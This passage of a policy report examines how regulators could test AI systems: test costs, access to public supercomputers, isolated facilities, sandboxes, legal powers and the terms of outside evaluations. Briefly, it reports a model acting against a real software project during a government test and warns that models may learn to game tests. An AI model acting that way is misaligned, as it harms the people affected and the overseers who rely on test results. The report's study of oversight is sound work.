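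Germany instead gave the job to the Bundesnetzagentur, its regulator for networks such as energy and telecoms, under a law that took effect on 29 July 2026. The agency oversees AI in radio equipment and in sensitive areas such as education, critical infrastructure and worker management (Bundesnetzagentur, 2026). The financial supervisor BaFin, the regional media authorities and the existing product inspectorates continue to oversee their own fields. A new centre within the Bundesnetzagentur coordinates all these bodies and helps them with complex decisions.

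The German government's bill in the Bundestag provided for 33.2 specialist posts at the Bundesnetzagentur and 9.8 support posts. These would cost about €6.2 million a year, or €188,000 for each specialist, plus €3 million in one-off costs. The industry association Bitkom put the total for all German authorities at just over 60 additional staff, and warned that the authorities could manage their tasks only if they used AI themselves.

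The Bundesnetzagentur's 33 specialists will have to divide their time between running tests, handling complaints, advising companies, running a sandbox and representing Germany in Europe. A Bundestag committee added a duty to give the other authorities information and recommendations on how to carry out checks, so that they apply the Act in the same way. This could save an inspectorate from designing a test from scratch, but the inspectorate would still have to run the test. France, by contrast, plans to let its authorities call on PEReN's engineers.

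Spain and Germany would divide oversight in similar ways, although Spain has a single AI agency and Germany relies on its network regulator. In both countries, one central body would oversee AI that ranks job applicants, and it could build a team that tests such software repeatedly. Neither central body would oversee the X-ray system. Spain's medicines agency oversees medical devices, and in Germany much of that work falls to regional authorities, which are unlikely to have an AI laboratory each.

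Companies have so far done most of the testing themselves. In 2025 Spain chose 12 high-risk systems for a pilot sandbox, in which the companies assessed their own products against the Act's requirements with official guidance. Officials learned from the pilot what the requirements mean in practice, and AESIA has since published guides based on it. But the pilot did not independently measure how often a product fails. Neither AESIA nor the Bundesnetzagentur seems to have published a test of a company's AI system.

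The Bundesnetzagentur may find it easier to start, because it already has a laboratory that checks whether radio equipment causes interference. Its staff are used to buying a product, testing it and defending the result against the manufacturer. AESIA's advantage is that it works only on AI, so its engineers do not have to compete for budget with work on power lines and mobile networks.

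## Is computing power the main constraint?

For most tests a regulator might run, labelled data and people's time cost much more than processors. Governments have spent heavily on public supercomputers for AI, but a share of that computing power is not regulators' main need.

The three worked examples below use assumed prices. Renting a graphics processing unit (GPU), the type of processor that runs most AI models, costs $3 an hour. Using a commercial model costs $10 per million tokens, the fragments of words that it reads and writes. Each person's time costs $205 an hour, about what the Volpe Center charges for an analyst.

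### What three tests would cost

Suppose the medical-device regulator wants to know how often the X-ray system detects a collapsed lung. It expects a rate of about 90% and wants to know the true figure to within 3 percentage points, with 95% confidence. The number of collapsed lungs it needs is

1.96² × 0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 0.03² ≈ 385

where 1.96 is the standard multiplier for 95% confidence. If 2% of X-rays show a collapsed lung, the regulator needs about 19,250 X-rays to find 385. A hospital that takes 200 chest X-rays a day would need more than three months to produce them.

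If the system takes ten seconds per image, it needs about 53 GPU-hours, which cost $160. Two radiologists who each spend two minutes on every image together need almost 1,300 hours, which cost $263,000. A clinician, a statistician and an engineer might spend another 400 hours between them designing the test, connecting the software and analysing the results.

The regulator could save most of the radiologists' time by searching hospital records for 385 known cases of collapsed lung and adding the same number of normal X-rays. Checking those 770 images would cost only about $10,500. But the records include only the cases that somebody noticed, which tend to be the obvious ones, so the system would probably look better than it is.

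Comparing the hospital's old and new X-ray machines takes even more data. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 90% to 85% in the share of collapsed lungs the AI finds, the regulator needs about 680 X-rays showing a collapsed lung from each type of machine.

Testing a chatbot produces a lot of text. Suppose Ofcom wants to know how often a chatbot describes methods of self-harm to a child. The chatbot may answer the same question differently each time, so Ofcom runs each of 5,000 prompts ten times. At 3,000 tokens per conversation and $10 per million tokens, the test uses 150 million tokens and costs $1,500.

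Somebody then has to grade 50,000 answers. Grading them by hand, at two minutes each, would take almost 1,700 hours and cost about $340,000. A second AI model could do it for roughly another $1,500, but Ofcom would have to check that its grades match people's. That check would cost $20,500 if two people each spent three minutes on each of 1,000 answers. Writing believable prompts, running the test and analysing the results might take another 600 hours.

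Even a test of this size cannot rule out rare failures. If none of the 5,000 prompts produced a harmful answer, the true rate could still be as high as 0.06%, or 600 in every million conversations. That estimate assumes the prompts resemble what children type. Repeating the same prompts more times would not help much, because ten answers to one prompt reveal less than one answer to each of ten different prompts.

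The third example uses an open-weight model, which a regulator can test on its own computers. The regulator might want to know whether extra training removes the model's safeguards. Running eight GPUs day and night for two weeks uses 2,688 GPU-hours and costs about $8,100. Two engineers working on the test for five weeks cost $82,000.

| Test | Computing | Labelling or checking | Other staff time | Computing as a share of the total |
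|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray system, 19,250 images | $160 | $263,000 | $82,000 | 0.05% |
| Chatbot, 50,000 answers | $3,000 | $20,500 | $123,000 | 2% |
| Open-weight model, 2,688 GPU-hours | $8,100 | None | $82,000 | 9% |

The staff hours are guesses, but they would have to be far too high to change the result. In the third example, computing would cost more than staff only if the engineers finished in less than 40 hours. Tripling the price of a GPU would raise computing's share of the cost to only 23%.

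These sums also suggest that a regulator should usually rent servers. If a server with eight GPUs cost $350,000, it would have to run continuously for about 20 months before buying it became cheaper than renting, even if electricity and maintenance were free.

### Why AI agents cost more to test

An AI agent works through a task in many steps, and the model usually processes the whole history again at each one. If every step adds 2,000 tokens, a task with 100 steps takes 2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 100), or about 10 million tokens. A test with 200 tasks and ten attempts at each uses about 20 billion tokens. At $10 per million tokens, that costs about $200,000, which is more than the entire chatbot test.

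Providers often charge less for text that a model has already processed. A 90% discount on that text would cut the bill to about $24,000. But a task with ten times as many steps uses about a hundred times as many tokens, unless the agent summarises or discards some of its history. Computing could therefore become a serious cost as companies give agents longer tasks.

Agents also need a test environment. To test one that handles insurance claims, engineers have to build a copy of the insurer's software, fill it with invented customers and reset it after every attempt. Someone then has to check 200,000 steps for mistakes. Staff costs rise along with computing costs, so even for agents, extra processors would solve only part of the problem.

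### Can regulators use public supercomputers?

A regulator that does need a lot of computing power can consider several public programmes or rent from a commercial provider under a government contract. The table shows the most promising route in each case.

| Source | Can a regulator apply? | Time to get access | Confidential data |
|---|---|---|---|
| US National AI Research Resource | Yes | Up to three months for a decision, then one to three weeks to set up | Applicants must declare it; only some systems are suitable |
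| UK AI Research Resource, Gateway route | Unclear | About a month | Allowed on Isambard-AI, mostly at the user's own risk |
| EuroHPC, AI for Science route | Yes, for scientific research | Up to a month after a deadline; deadlines are about two months apart | Depends on the computer |
| Government cloud contracts | Yes, as a customer | Possibly days with an existing account; longer for a new purchase | Allowed if the contract and security settings cover it |

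The US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) gives researchers free use of government supercomputers and donated commercial services. Federal, state and local agencies are eligible, according to *NAIRR Program*, a call for proposals from the Argonne supercomputing centre (ALCF). *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026) gives benchmarking existing models as an example of a suitable project, so a regulator's test could fit. It also describes a smaller start-up award, which takes two weeks to review and lasts up to three months. That would probably suit a regulator better than the full programme.

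The conditions are harder for a regulator to accept than the wait. Users must make their research products openly available, and NAIRR publishes project leaders' names and details of their awards. A committee with a representative from every provider matches projects to computers. Dahan and colleagues list OpenAI and Anthropic among the providers, so a regulator that planned to test either company's models could inadvertently warn that company. Applicants who want only government-funded computers can ask to be hidden from the private partners, and a regulator would be wise to do so.

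In September 2026 the National Science Foundation gave the San Diego Supercomputer Center $35 million over five years to run a NAIRR operations centre with a partner in Texas. Bruch (2026) writes in *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* that the centre will coordinate the providers, build a single portal and help users. This should make applying easier. About 900 groups of researchers, educators and students used the pilot in its first two and a half years. However, Bruch describes the service as being for these users and does not mention regulators.

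Britain's AI Research Resource (AIRR) includes the Isambard-AI supercomputer in Bristol and Zenith in Cambridge. Its Gateway route offers up to 10,000 GPU-hours, according to *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers* by UKRI, the national research funder. That is almost four times as many as the open-weight example needs. UKRI chooses applicants partly at random when demand is high. It favours those who have not used AIRR before, which would help most regulators.

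It is unclear whether regulators can apply to use AIRR. DSIT's *AIRR heterogeneous supercomputer host site selection* describes it as free for public sector organisations. But November 2025 guidance from UKRI lists businesses, charities, other nonprofits and research organisations, including NHS bodies, as eligible, and does not name regulators. A regulator could avoid this uncertainty by joining a university's application.

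Two other British offers in July 2026 were less suitable:

- *AI open access call* invited the public sector to apply for between 50,000 and 1.4 million GPU-hours, but for scientific subjects such as fusion and medical research. Applicants also had to review one another's proposals, so a company might have read a regulator's plan to test its product.
- *Cloud access call* offered up to £400,000 of commercial cloud computing to each of about 20 small and medium-sized companies. Regulators could not apply.

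The government can pause projects under the open access call to make room for urgent national work. AISI already has priority use of public computing, but no sector regulator seems to have a similar right.

The European Union shares its supercomputers through a body called EuroHPC. In April 2026 it oversaw 19 AI Factories, which combine a supercomputer with expert support (EuroHPC JU, 2026). Small companies and beginners can get a first trial within two working days (EuroHPC JU, *AI Factories Access Calls*). For larger projects of up to 50,000 GPU-hours, small companies get approval within four working days (EuroHPC JU, *Fast Lane Access to AI factories*).

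Public authorities cannot use these industrial routes, according to EuroHPC JU. They have to apply under its *Call for Proposals for AI for Science and Collaborative EU Projects* (2025), which supports scientific research. A regulator that just missed a deadline could wait about three months for equipment that a start-up gets in days. The regulator could get a decision within three weeks through Benchmark Access, according to IT4Innovations' *How to access European supercomputers in 2026*, but that route is meant for checking how software performs on a particular computer. Research users also have to publish their results, according to EuroHPC JU's *Access to EuroHPC Systems*.

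A regulator that rents from a commercial cloud company avoids most of these conditions. It does not have to publish its results or persuade scientists that its project is original. British public bodies can use G-Cloud, a set of agreements the government has already negotiated with suppliers. American agencies can buy services that have passed FedRAMP, a government security review. The regulator has to pay, but the bill for a test like the open-weight example should be manageable. It also has to check who owns the cloud, because Google, Microsoft and Amazon all develop AI models as well as renting out computers.

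### Why regulators need isolated test facilities

Requiring scientists to publish in return for free computing is reasonable, but the same requirement can ruin a regulator's investigation. A medical device regulator may hold patients' X-rays, a manufacturer's secrets and a set of test images that no developer should see. Most research supercomputers also serve many users at once, which creates a security problem for such data.

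LUMI, a EuroHPC supercomputer in Finland, sends data between its processors without encryption, and an attacker who gained an administrator's powers could read every user's files on the shared storage. For these reasons, Kielipankki's *Processing of Sensitive Data* judges the Finnish centre's supercomputers, including LUMI, unsuitable for medical records. Users must check whether LUMI's security is good enough for their data, and they may not upload sensitive personal data that would require extra protection unless the parties agree otherwise (LUMI, 2026). LUMI's AI Factory offers separate environments for sensitive data, so a regulator with such data would have to ask for one.

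Isambard-AI is more permissive, but it leaves much of the risk with the user. The University of Bristol's *Access Terms* allow work at OFFICIAL, the British government's lowest security classification, including the more sensitive material within it if users add their own protections. Users may also upload health data, but the university's *Data Processing Terms* keep them legally responsible for it and limit the university's liability to £1,000. The access terms require users to make all results freely available, which would be awkward for a regulator with an unfinished case.

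Some of the American programme's computers may suit confidential work better. Dahan and colleagues list one secure system for statistical analysis of federal data. They tell applicants to declare any health records or company data in advance. A regulator would still have to check that the system could run the product it wanted to test.

AI agents make isolation more important because they can act as well as leak information. AISI reported in October 2026 that a model had acted against a real software project during an AISI test that July. A regulator testing an agent that sends payments should give it an imitation bank and no connection to a real one. The facility should block internet connections unless the test needs them, keep real passwords from the agent, and store the logs where the agent cannot change them. A person must be able to stop the test immediately.

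An agent isolated in an imitation bank may behave differently than it would in a real one. Engineers can make the imitation more realistic, but that takes time, and they must secure each feature they add. Small regulators have a good reason to share such a facility, since most would use it only occasionally and few have the security staff to run it safely.

French regulators have started to discuss something similar. A working group from their network of independent authorities has met quarterly since 2024, and one of its tasks is to examine whether some authorities could share secure infrastructure for AI applications that contain sensitive data. The group presented its first findings in June 2026, according to Arcep's *Biannual meeting of independent and public administrative authorities*. The network's nine members include the competition, financial markets and data protection authorities,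 but not the medicines agency.

The discussion concerns AI that regulators use in their own work, for example to search case files. A secure computer for that purpose could also run some tests of companies' products, though testing an unpredictable agent on a system that holds case files would be unwise. The authorities have not announced a facility, a budget or an opening date, so the idea has not yet reached the first of the four stages.

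### What regulators learn from sandboxes

A regulator can avoid supplying much of the computing by setting up a sandbox, where companies usually run the tests themselves. The regulator also learns where its rules are unclear or out of date.

The AI Airlock is the MHRA's sandbox for AI medical devices. Its pilot ran from April 2024 to March 2025 and produced four case studies (MHRA, *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report*, 2025). The second phase ran until March 2026 and covered seven technologies, including software that writes clinical notes and AI for diagnosing cancer and rare diseases (MHRA, *Advancing AI regulation in healthcare*, 2026).

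In the second phase, each project began with a problem that current rules handle badly. The MHRA helped each company turn its problem into a hypothesis and advised on how to test it. According to the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report*, the companies did all the virtual and real-world testing and analysed the results themselves. They presumably also supplied or rented most of the computing. The MHRA also held workshops where people from different organisations worked through simulated cases.

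The Airlock's findings are mainly about how to regulate. One is that products built on large language models can drift beyond their intended purpose if nothing restrains them. For example, software meant only to summarise a consultation might start to suggest a diagnosis, which could bring it under stricter rules. Another is that when a plan lets a manufacturer update its software within limits agreed in advance, those limits should reflect what matters to patients. A two-point fall in accuracy might be harmless in software that sorts routine letters but dangerous in software that looks for collapsed lungs.

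These lessons have reached people who can change the rules. By October 2025, the MHRA was passing the pilot's findings to the National Commission on AI in healthcare, according to MHRA's *How the AI Airlock is charting a path for regulating AI* (2025). The government has since accepted the Commission's recommendations, so the Airlock has probably influenced policy. But the MHRA says its *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* is not formal guidance, and the agency has not publicly linked any particular Airlock test to a decision about a product.

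The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) runs two AI testing schemes and helps to supply the computing for one of them. That scheme, the Supercharged Sandbox, launched with the chip company Nvidia in 2025, gives financial companies access to processors, data and software for early experiments. In the other, AI Live Testing, companies try products that are closer to market in real conditions while discussing with FCA staff how to measure and control the risks.

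The Supercharged Sandbox gives the FCA an early view of what companies want to build. Live Testing should reveal more about risk, because real customers make mistakes and ask questions that designers did not expect. The FCA does not seem to have published error rates for products in either scheme, so outsiders cannot tell how much it has learned about whether the products work.

All these schemes, like the EU's Testing and Experimentation Facilities, depend on companies volunteering, and those that do have a reason to choose tests they expect to do well on. A sandbox can still teach officials what a good test looks like, which will help them when they have to investigate a company that did not volunteer.

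The MHRA could get stronger evidence from the Airlock without buying processors. It could collect several hundred labelled X-rays that no company has seen and ask each company with a suitable product to run its software on them while an official watches. The company would supply the computing. The MHRA would have to pay radiologists to label the images, and it would then have to keep the images secret, as NIST does with its photographs.

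## What stops a test result from being used in a regulatory decision?

Companies use sandboxes voluntarily. To investigate a company that doesn't want to cooperate, a regulator needs the legal right to examine the product, a way to get the result from whoever did the test, and enough evidence to defend its decision in court. It also needs to finish the testing while the result is still relevant.

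### Powers to demand access

The EU's AI Act formally gives national authorities broad powers. Under Article 74, the provider of a high-risk system must give the authority full access to the system's documentation and to the data used to train, validate and test it. The authority can see the source code only if it needs the code to judge whether the system complies and the documents and data have proved insufficient. For the X-ray system in the earlier example, the authority could check how many training images came from machines like the hospital's new ones, which might explain the missed cases without the source code.

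Article 74 does not mention a model's weights, so a company could argue that they are neither data nor source code. The company that sells the X-ray system also does not have the weights, because another firm owns the underlying model. For such cases, Article 75 lets a national authority ask the Commission's AI Office for missing information about a general-purpose model. The office has 30 days to supply what it considers relevant.

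These powers will be of little use before December 2027, when the first high-risk requirements start to apply. Until then, authorities can use older product-safety powers to buy a product under a false name and take it apart. That works well for a toy or an image generator, but badly for software that a company installs only in hospitals.

In Britain, the ICO can make an organisation commission and pay for a report to help an investigation, according to the government's *Data Use and Access Act factsheet*. The power came into force on 5 February 2026, according to the law firm Kingsley Napley. The organisation nominates an expert to write the report, and the ICO can reject the nominee. Data Protection Report's *UK data protection reform* (2025) compares this to the "skilled person" reports that British financial regulators can already require.

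The ICO can also compel witnesses to attend interviews. The day before the powers took effect, William Malcolm told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that the ICO would "not hesitate" to use them to protect the public. In June, the ICO's *One year on* (2026) said the regulator would use them where necessary in the most serious cases, though its guidance on the procedure was still a draft. The ICO does not seem to have announced a report on an AI system under the new power.

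AI safety institutes can ask developers to submit models for testing but cannot require it. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to AISI in September 2026. The British government's published memorandum with OpenAI, from July 2025, promises closer technical cooperation with AISI but is not legally binding.

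### Can a regulator lend its powers to a tester?

A regulator with the right to examine a system may have no staff who can test it. The AI Act lets the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate general-purpose models on its behalf, but Article 74 has no similar clause for national authorities. They can probably use outside engineers anyway, because the Act's duty of confidentiality covers everyone involved in applying it. However, a company might go to court if an authority sent its source code to a university.

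The Act gives more help to equality bodies. If a company's documents do not show whether a high-risk system discriminates, an equality body can ask the market surveillance authority to organise a test, and the equality body must be closely involved in it. The equality body therefore doesn't need its own laboratory, provided the market surveillance authority has access to one.

American law lets the FDA give a company's confidential information to a contractor that needs it for the FDA's work, as long as the contractor takes security precautions. But FDA staff generally may not reveal trade secrets outside their own department, so the agency would need legal advice before sending a manufacturer's code to a laboratory elsewhere in government.

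Under the ICO's new power, the company under investigation hires the expert and can let that person into its systems. This costs the ICO little and avoids many disputes about access. But the company also nominates its own examiner, so the ICO has to be able to recognise a weak nominee.

### Why a finding may not reach the regulator

A regulator may be unable to use a test result because it is classified, even if an institute has already found the fault that the regulator is looking for. CAISI's agreements with developers allow for classified tests, and evaluators from across government can take part in its evaluations, according to NIST. An FDA engineer with a security clearance might help with a test and learn of a weakness in a model that many medical products use, but the engineer could not describe it in a letter to a manufacturer whose staff have no clearance.

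Intelligence agencies often get round this by writing an unclassified summary that they can share more widely. An institute could do the same for a regulator. The FDA could use the summary to decide where to look, but it would probably have to repeat the test in the open before it acted.

Laws on business secrets also slow the sharing of test results. An American official who discloses a company's trade secrets without legal authority commits a crime. So does an employee of Britain's Financial Conduct Authority who passes on confidential information about a firm, except where the law permits it. British law permits disclosure to some other regulators, but officials who risk prosecution will want to check with a lawyer first.

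The agreements between institutes and developers serve purposes other than regulatory decisions. NIST describes CAISI's agreements as supporting information-sharing and "driving voluntary product improvements", and its announcement does not mention enforcement. Private testers also have strict confidentiality rules. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. Its *How we protect confidential information* (2026) says that only the researchers directly involved may know about an unreleased model, and that they discuss it by codename.

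A confidentiality agreement does not usually protect an evaluator from a court order. The Federal Trade Commission, for instance, can demand documents from anyone who may have information relevant to an investigation, including a private evaluator. The commission would have to weigh such a demand against the likelihood that developers would then show evaluators less.

### What Anthropic lets METR publish

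METR's arrangement with Anthropic shows how much the terms matter. In October 2026 six METR employees began working inside the company with access similar to that of its own staff. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the aim is to close the gap between what evaluators and a company know about the company's systems. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that METR can publish its conclusions without an Anthropic veto, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) notes that Anthropic can require METR to remove certain sensitive findings.

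METR published its first big assessment under these terms on 5 November, examining how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic could redact any non-public information. Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative", according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster.

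An earlier review had much worse terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explain in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed that review or cut any part of it. Anthropic made no redactions, however, and METR changed only minor points in response to its comments. This is probably because the reviewers had seen only an internal report, whereas the November team had seen a great deal of other private data. Testers with better access can report more private information, which the company may then want to remove.

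The subject probably also mattered, because competitors would like to have evidence about how quickly a company's research is going. In Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), a person with experience of such dealings said that what labs consider crucial intellectual property can overlap with evidence about a model's risk. A test of how often an X-ray system misses a collapsed lung should cause fewer arguments, because a rival can learn little from an error rate about how to build a better system.

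The best feature of METR's terms is that they let it say when Anthropic has made cuts and whether METR's findings depended on the missing evidence. A regulator that reads the November assessment therefore knows that there is more evidence to ask for. Other evaluators may get weaker terms. *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic keeps a right to review and approve reports by firms that are new to this work. OpenAI said that it usually removes secret details but does not want to approve whole reports.

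### What a court would want to know

A regulator must be ready for the company to challenge the result. In many civil cases, the regulator has to show that its version of the facts is more likely true than not. American federal judges can exclude an expert's evidence if the method is unreliable, and they may consider the method's known error rate. Under EU product law, a company usually gets at least ten working days to respond before an authority restricts its product.

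A weak measurement can damage a sound case, as a British dispute over paper records shows. In 2019 the data protection regulator, the ICO, fined a London pharmacy company, Doorstep Dispensaree, £275,000 for leaving patients' documents in unlocked containers. The medicines regulator, the MHRA, had found them while investigating something else. The ICO relied on an estimate of about 500,000 documents when they could have been counted, and a later count found fewer than 75,000. In 2021 a tribunal cut the fine to £92,000, although the company had still broken the law.

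A chatbot's answers vary, so a second tester only has to find a similar rate of harmful answers, not get identical answers. If one tester finds 40 harmful answers in 5,000 conversations and another finds 46, chance easily explains the difference. If the second finds 90, the difference is a problem for the regulator, and may mean that the company changed the model between the two tests.

The regulator therefore has to prove which version it tested. If it holds a copy of the model, an engineer can calculate a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. That does not work for a model on the developer's own servers, but the ICO can formally require a company to state which version was running. A company that knowingly gives a false answer commits a crime.

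Testers should also write down what they did while they still remember it. *STREAM* (2025) is a reporting standard that Luca Righetti of the research group GovAI and colleagues developed after consulting 23 experts. It aims to help outsiders judge whether a report has enough detail to show how rigorous a test was. It covers chemical and biological risks first and is intended for developers' public reports. A regulator would need more, such as the raw outputs and a tester willing to answer a lawyer's questions. A tester who has promised a developer confidentiality may be unable to answer them.

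### How regulators proved that Volkswagen had cheated

The best-documented case of regulators using tests to uncover a problem with an algorithm involves ordinary car software, not AI. In 2013 a nonprofit, the International Council on Clean Transportation, hired engineers at West Virginia University to measure the exhaust of three diesel cars. The engineers did not need the manufacturers' permission because anyone could rent or borrow these cars.

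Two of the three cars were Volkswagens, and both passed the standard test in a laboratory owned by California's air regulator. On the road, one emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 35 times the legal limit and the other at up to 20 times. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit.

After the university published its results in May 2014, Volkswagen blamed technical faults and recalled cars to update their software. The California regulator tested updated cars and found that they still polluted too much. It checked Volkswagen's explanations one by one, and none accounted for the excess pollution. California and the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) then made clear they would not approve Volkswagen's 2016 diesel cars without a proper explanation.

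In September 2015 Volkswagen admitted that its software detected the official test and turned the pollution controls fully on only during the test. The EPA issued a formal notice of violation that month. Volkswagen pleaded guilty to criminal charges in 2017 and agreed to pay a $2.8 billion penalty. The table lists objections that Volkswagen's lawyers could have raised and the evidence in the record against them.

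| Possible objection | What the record contained |
|---|---|
| The results concern other cars or older software | A list of models, model years and engine types, and tests from before and after the update |
| The car or the instrument was faulty | Results from both a university and a government laboratory |
| Road conditions caused the pollution | Results from several routes, and a BMW that did much better on similar drives |
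| Something other than the software was responsible | Volkswagen's admission, including the signals the software used, such as the position of the steering wheel |

The tests proved that something was wrong, but it took Volkswagen's confession to prove the cause. The company confessed because it could not sell its new cars without the regulators' approval. Many regulators that deal with AI lack this power. The ICO and the equality commission both told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that they could not refuse approval for a new AI product. The MHRA is better placed, at least for devices that need approval before sale.

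AI developers could have a similar problem without intending to cheat. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns that it is hard to tell whether a company's training has simply taught its models to game the tests. Like the university, a regulator can guard against this by comparing official test results with results from ordinary use.

### When the result is late or answers the wrong question

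Volkswagen's cars stayed on the road for years, so regulators could take 16 months to go from a published study to a formal notice. An AI model may not stay in use that long. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) gave a verdict in November on models that Anthropic had in mid-July, 16 weeks earlier. METR had already published an evaluation of a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, in September.

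How much a delay matters depends on the decision. To take a product off the market, a regulator needs to know that the current version is dangerous. To fine a company for what it did last year, the regulator needs a test of last year's version, and the company cannot avoid the fine by updating the software. The regulator should ask the company at the start of a case to keep a working copy of the version under investigation. If the company says that an update has fixed the fault, the regulator can check by running the same test on both versions.

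A case against the hotel comparison site Trivago shows how an old result can still count. Trivago had advertised that it helped people find the cheapest rates. Australia's competition regulator sued in 2018, and experts gave evidence about the site's ranking algorithm. The algorithm gave a lot of weight to how much booking sites paid Trivago for each click, and in 66.8% of listings it put a more expensive offer above a cheaper one. The court ruled against Trivago in 2020 and in 2022 ordered it to pay A$44.7 million for conduct that had ended by late 2019.

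The Trivago figure was persuasive because it measured almost exactly what the advertisements had promised. Discrimination is harder to measure because legal rules differ on what counts as evidence of it. In the earlier example of identical loan applications under different names, the assistant recommended 300 of 500 under one set of names and 260 of 500 under the other, so the second rate is 87% of the first. Under a rule of thumb that American government agencies adopted for employment in 1978, a ratio below 80% suggests discrimination, so a recruitment tool with these results would pass. British law sets no minimum percentage for direct discrimination, and the same result could be evidence of it because only the names differed. Engineers cannot settle which rule applies, so the regulator's lawyers should help design the test.

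Laws and company policies sometimes set thresholds that nobody can measure well. METR agreed with Anthropic that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it "plausible" that they had already crossed the level at which Anthropic had promised to treat AI research by AI as an early warning. If that level were a legal limit, a regulator that had to show that a breach was more likely than not would need more than a finding that one was "plausible". Cotra argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to escape human control, and that companies do not make standardised claims that outsiders could check.

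### Do testers depend too much on the companies they test?

A tester who relies on a company for access has a reason to stay on good terms with it. Von Knebel's *Bridging the Expertise Gap* describes a related danger, information capture, in which a regulator bases its decisions on evidence that the industry has selected. One of his examples is Boeing, which won the right to do much of its own safety certification. He argues that this contributed to the two 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people.

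In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) criticises METR in particular. METR acknowledges in its own reports that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit. He also points out that Anthropic can end METR's access at any time, whereas a bank cannot end its supervisor's access.

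METR does not accept payment for its evaluations, although companies give it access to models and free use of them, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. Other evaluators do take money. Anthropic pays the consultancy Accenture to evaluate it but has said that pooled or government funding would be better, according to Stanciuc (2026), *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*.

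The usual argument for relying on companies' cooperation is that testers would see far less without it, and METR's record supports this. Developers cooperated on 12 of the 15 reports that METR lists on particular models. The other three concern models from DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese developers that let anyone download their models. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw text of the models' reasoning, and no outsider could have got that access through a subscription.

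METR has also disagreed with Anthropic, which gives it access, over the early-warning level. That is some evidence against Gyges, though a disagreement about a threshold harms Anthropic much less than a finding that it should withdraw a product. METR has not yet had to publish such a finding under the new terms, so nobody knows how well the terms would work in that case.

A company's voluntary cooperation can help a regulator find out what to look for, but it is a poor basis for a penalty. If a voluntary test suggests that a chatbot's safeguards fail with children, Ofcom can use its own powers to demand the company's records and run a simple test from ordinary accounts. The company may then stop helping, but Ofcom would already have evidence that it obtained itself and can show to a court. To do this, Ofcom needs staff who understand the original finding well enough to repeat it. Von Knebel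 makes the same point about regulatory capture in general, that regulators short of staff and money rely more on the companies they oversee.

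## Who should pay for shared capacity and decide what it tests?

A regulator without its own engineers can borrow them from a shared team, but whoever pays for the team usually influences what it tests. Governments mainly use four funding methods, sometimes in combination.

| Method | Example | Who mostly decides what to test | Regulators it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central budget | France's PEReN, which serves regulators free of charge | The ministers who approve its programme | Those with little money, and those whose work ministers consider important |
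| Payment per job | The Volpe Center, which charges about $205 an hour | The regulator that pays | Those with spare money and a clear question |
| Fees on regulated firms | The FDA, which charges manufacturers to review their devices | The regulator, within targets it negotiates with industry | Those that approve products before sale or oversee a rich industry |
| Short grants | Britain's Regulators' Pioneer Fund | The ministry that chooses the winning bids | Those with staff who can write a bid and start at once |

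### How each method affects testing

If a central budget pays for the shared team, a regulator with no spare money can use the same engineers as a rich one. The team can also spend a quiet month improving its tools, because it doesn't have to bill for its time. But when tests are free, regulators request more than the team can run, so somebody has to refuse some of them. A new government can also redirect the whole team at once, as the Trump administration did with the US Digital Service in 2025.

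Paying per job gives a regulator control over its own test, but it has to fund the test from the same budget as its other work. Suppose a test takes two evaluators four months, and each evaluator costs £100,000 a year, including overheads. The staff alone would cost about £67,000. That is only 0.4% of the equality commission's budget, but the budget is frozen and has little room for anything new. The commission might go without a test that could reveal serious discrimination, while Ofcom could afford one to settle a minor point.

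American medical device manufacturers have paid the FDA to review their products since Congress introduced the fees in 2002. Every five years the FDA negotiates the fees and its target review times with the industry, and Congress then has to renew the law. The fees add to the agency's taxpayer funding, but the targets mainly reward quick reviews of new products, which gives the FDA less reason to retest an X-ray system that hospitals already use.

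A regulator also needs a clear list of firms to charge. Ofcom can draw one up, but the equality commission covers nearly every employer and service provider in Britain, so its fee would amount to a general tax on business. A shared team could have its own small levy. Twenty evaluators would cost £2 million a year, or £2,000 per company if 1,000 companies split it equally. But banks would probably object to paying for tests of hospital software, and Parliament would have to decide which companies must pay.

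### What short grants have bought in Britain

The British government has relied heavily on short grants to improve regulators' AI skills. In February 2024 it announced £10 million for research and practical tools, possibly including new ones for examining AI systems, according to UKTIN's *UK signals step change for regulators to strengthen AI leadership*. At £100,000 per evaluator per year, that would pay for a shared team of 20 for five years. The government does not seem to have published how much of the money regulators spent or what they bought with it.

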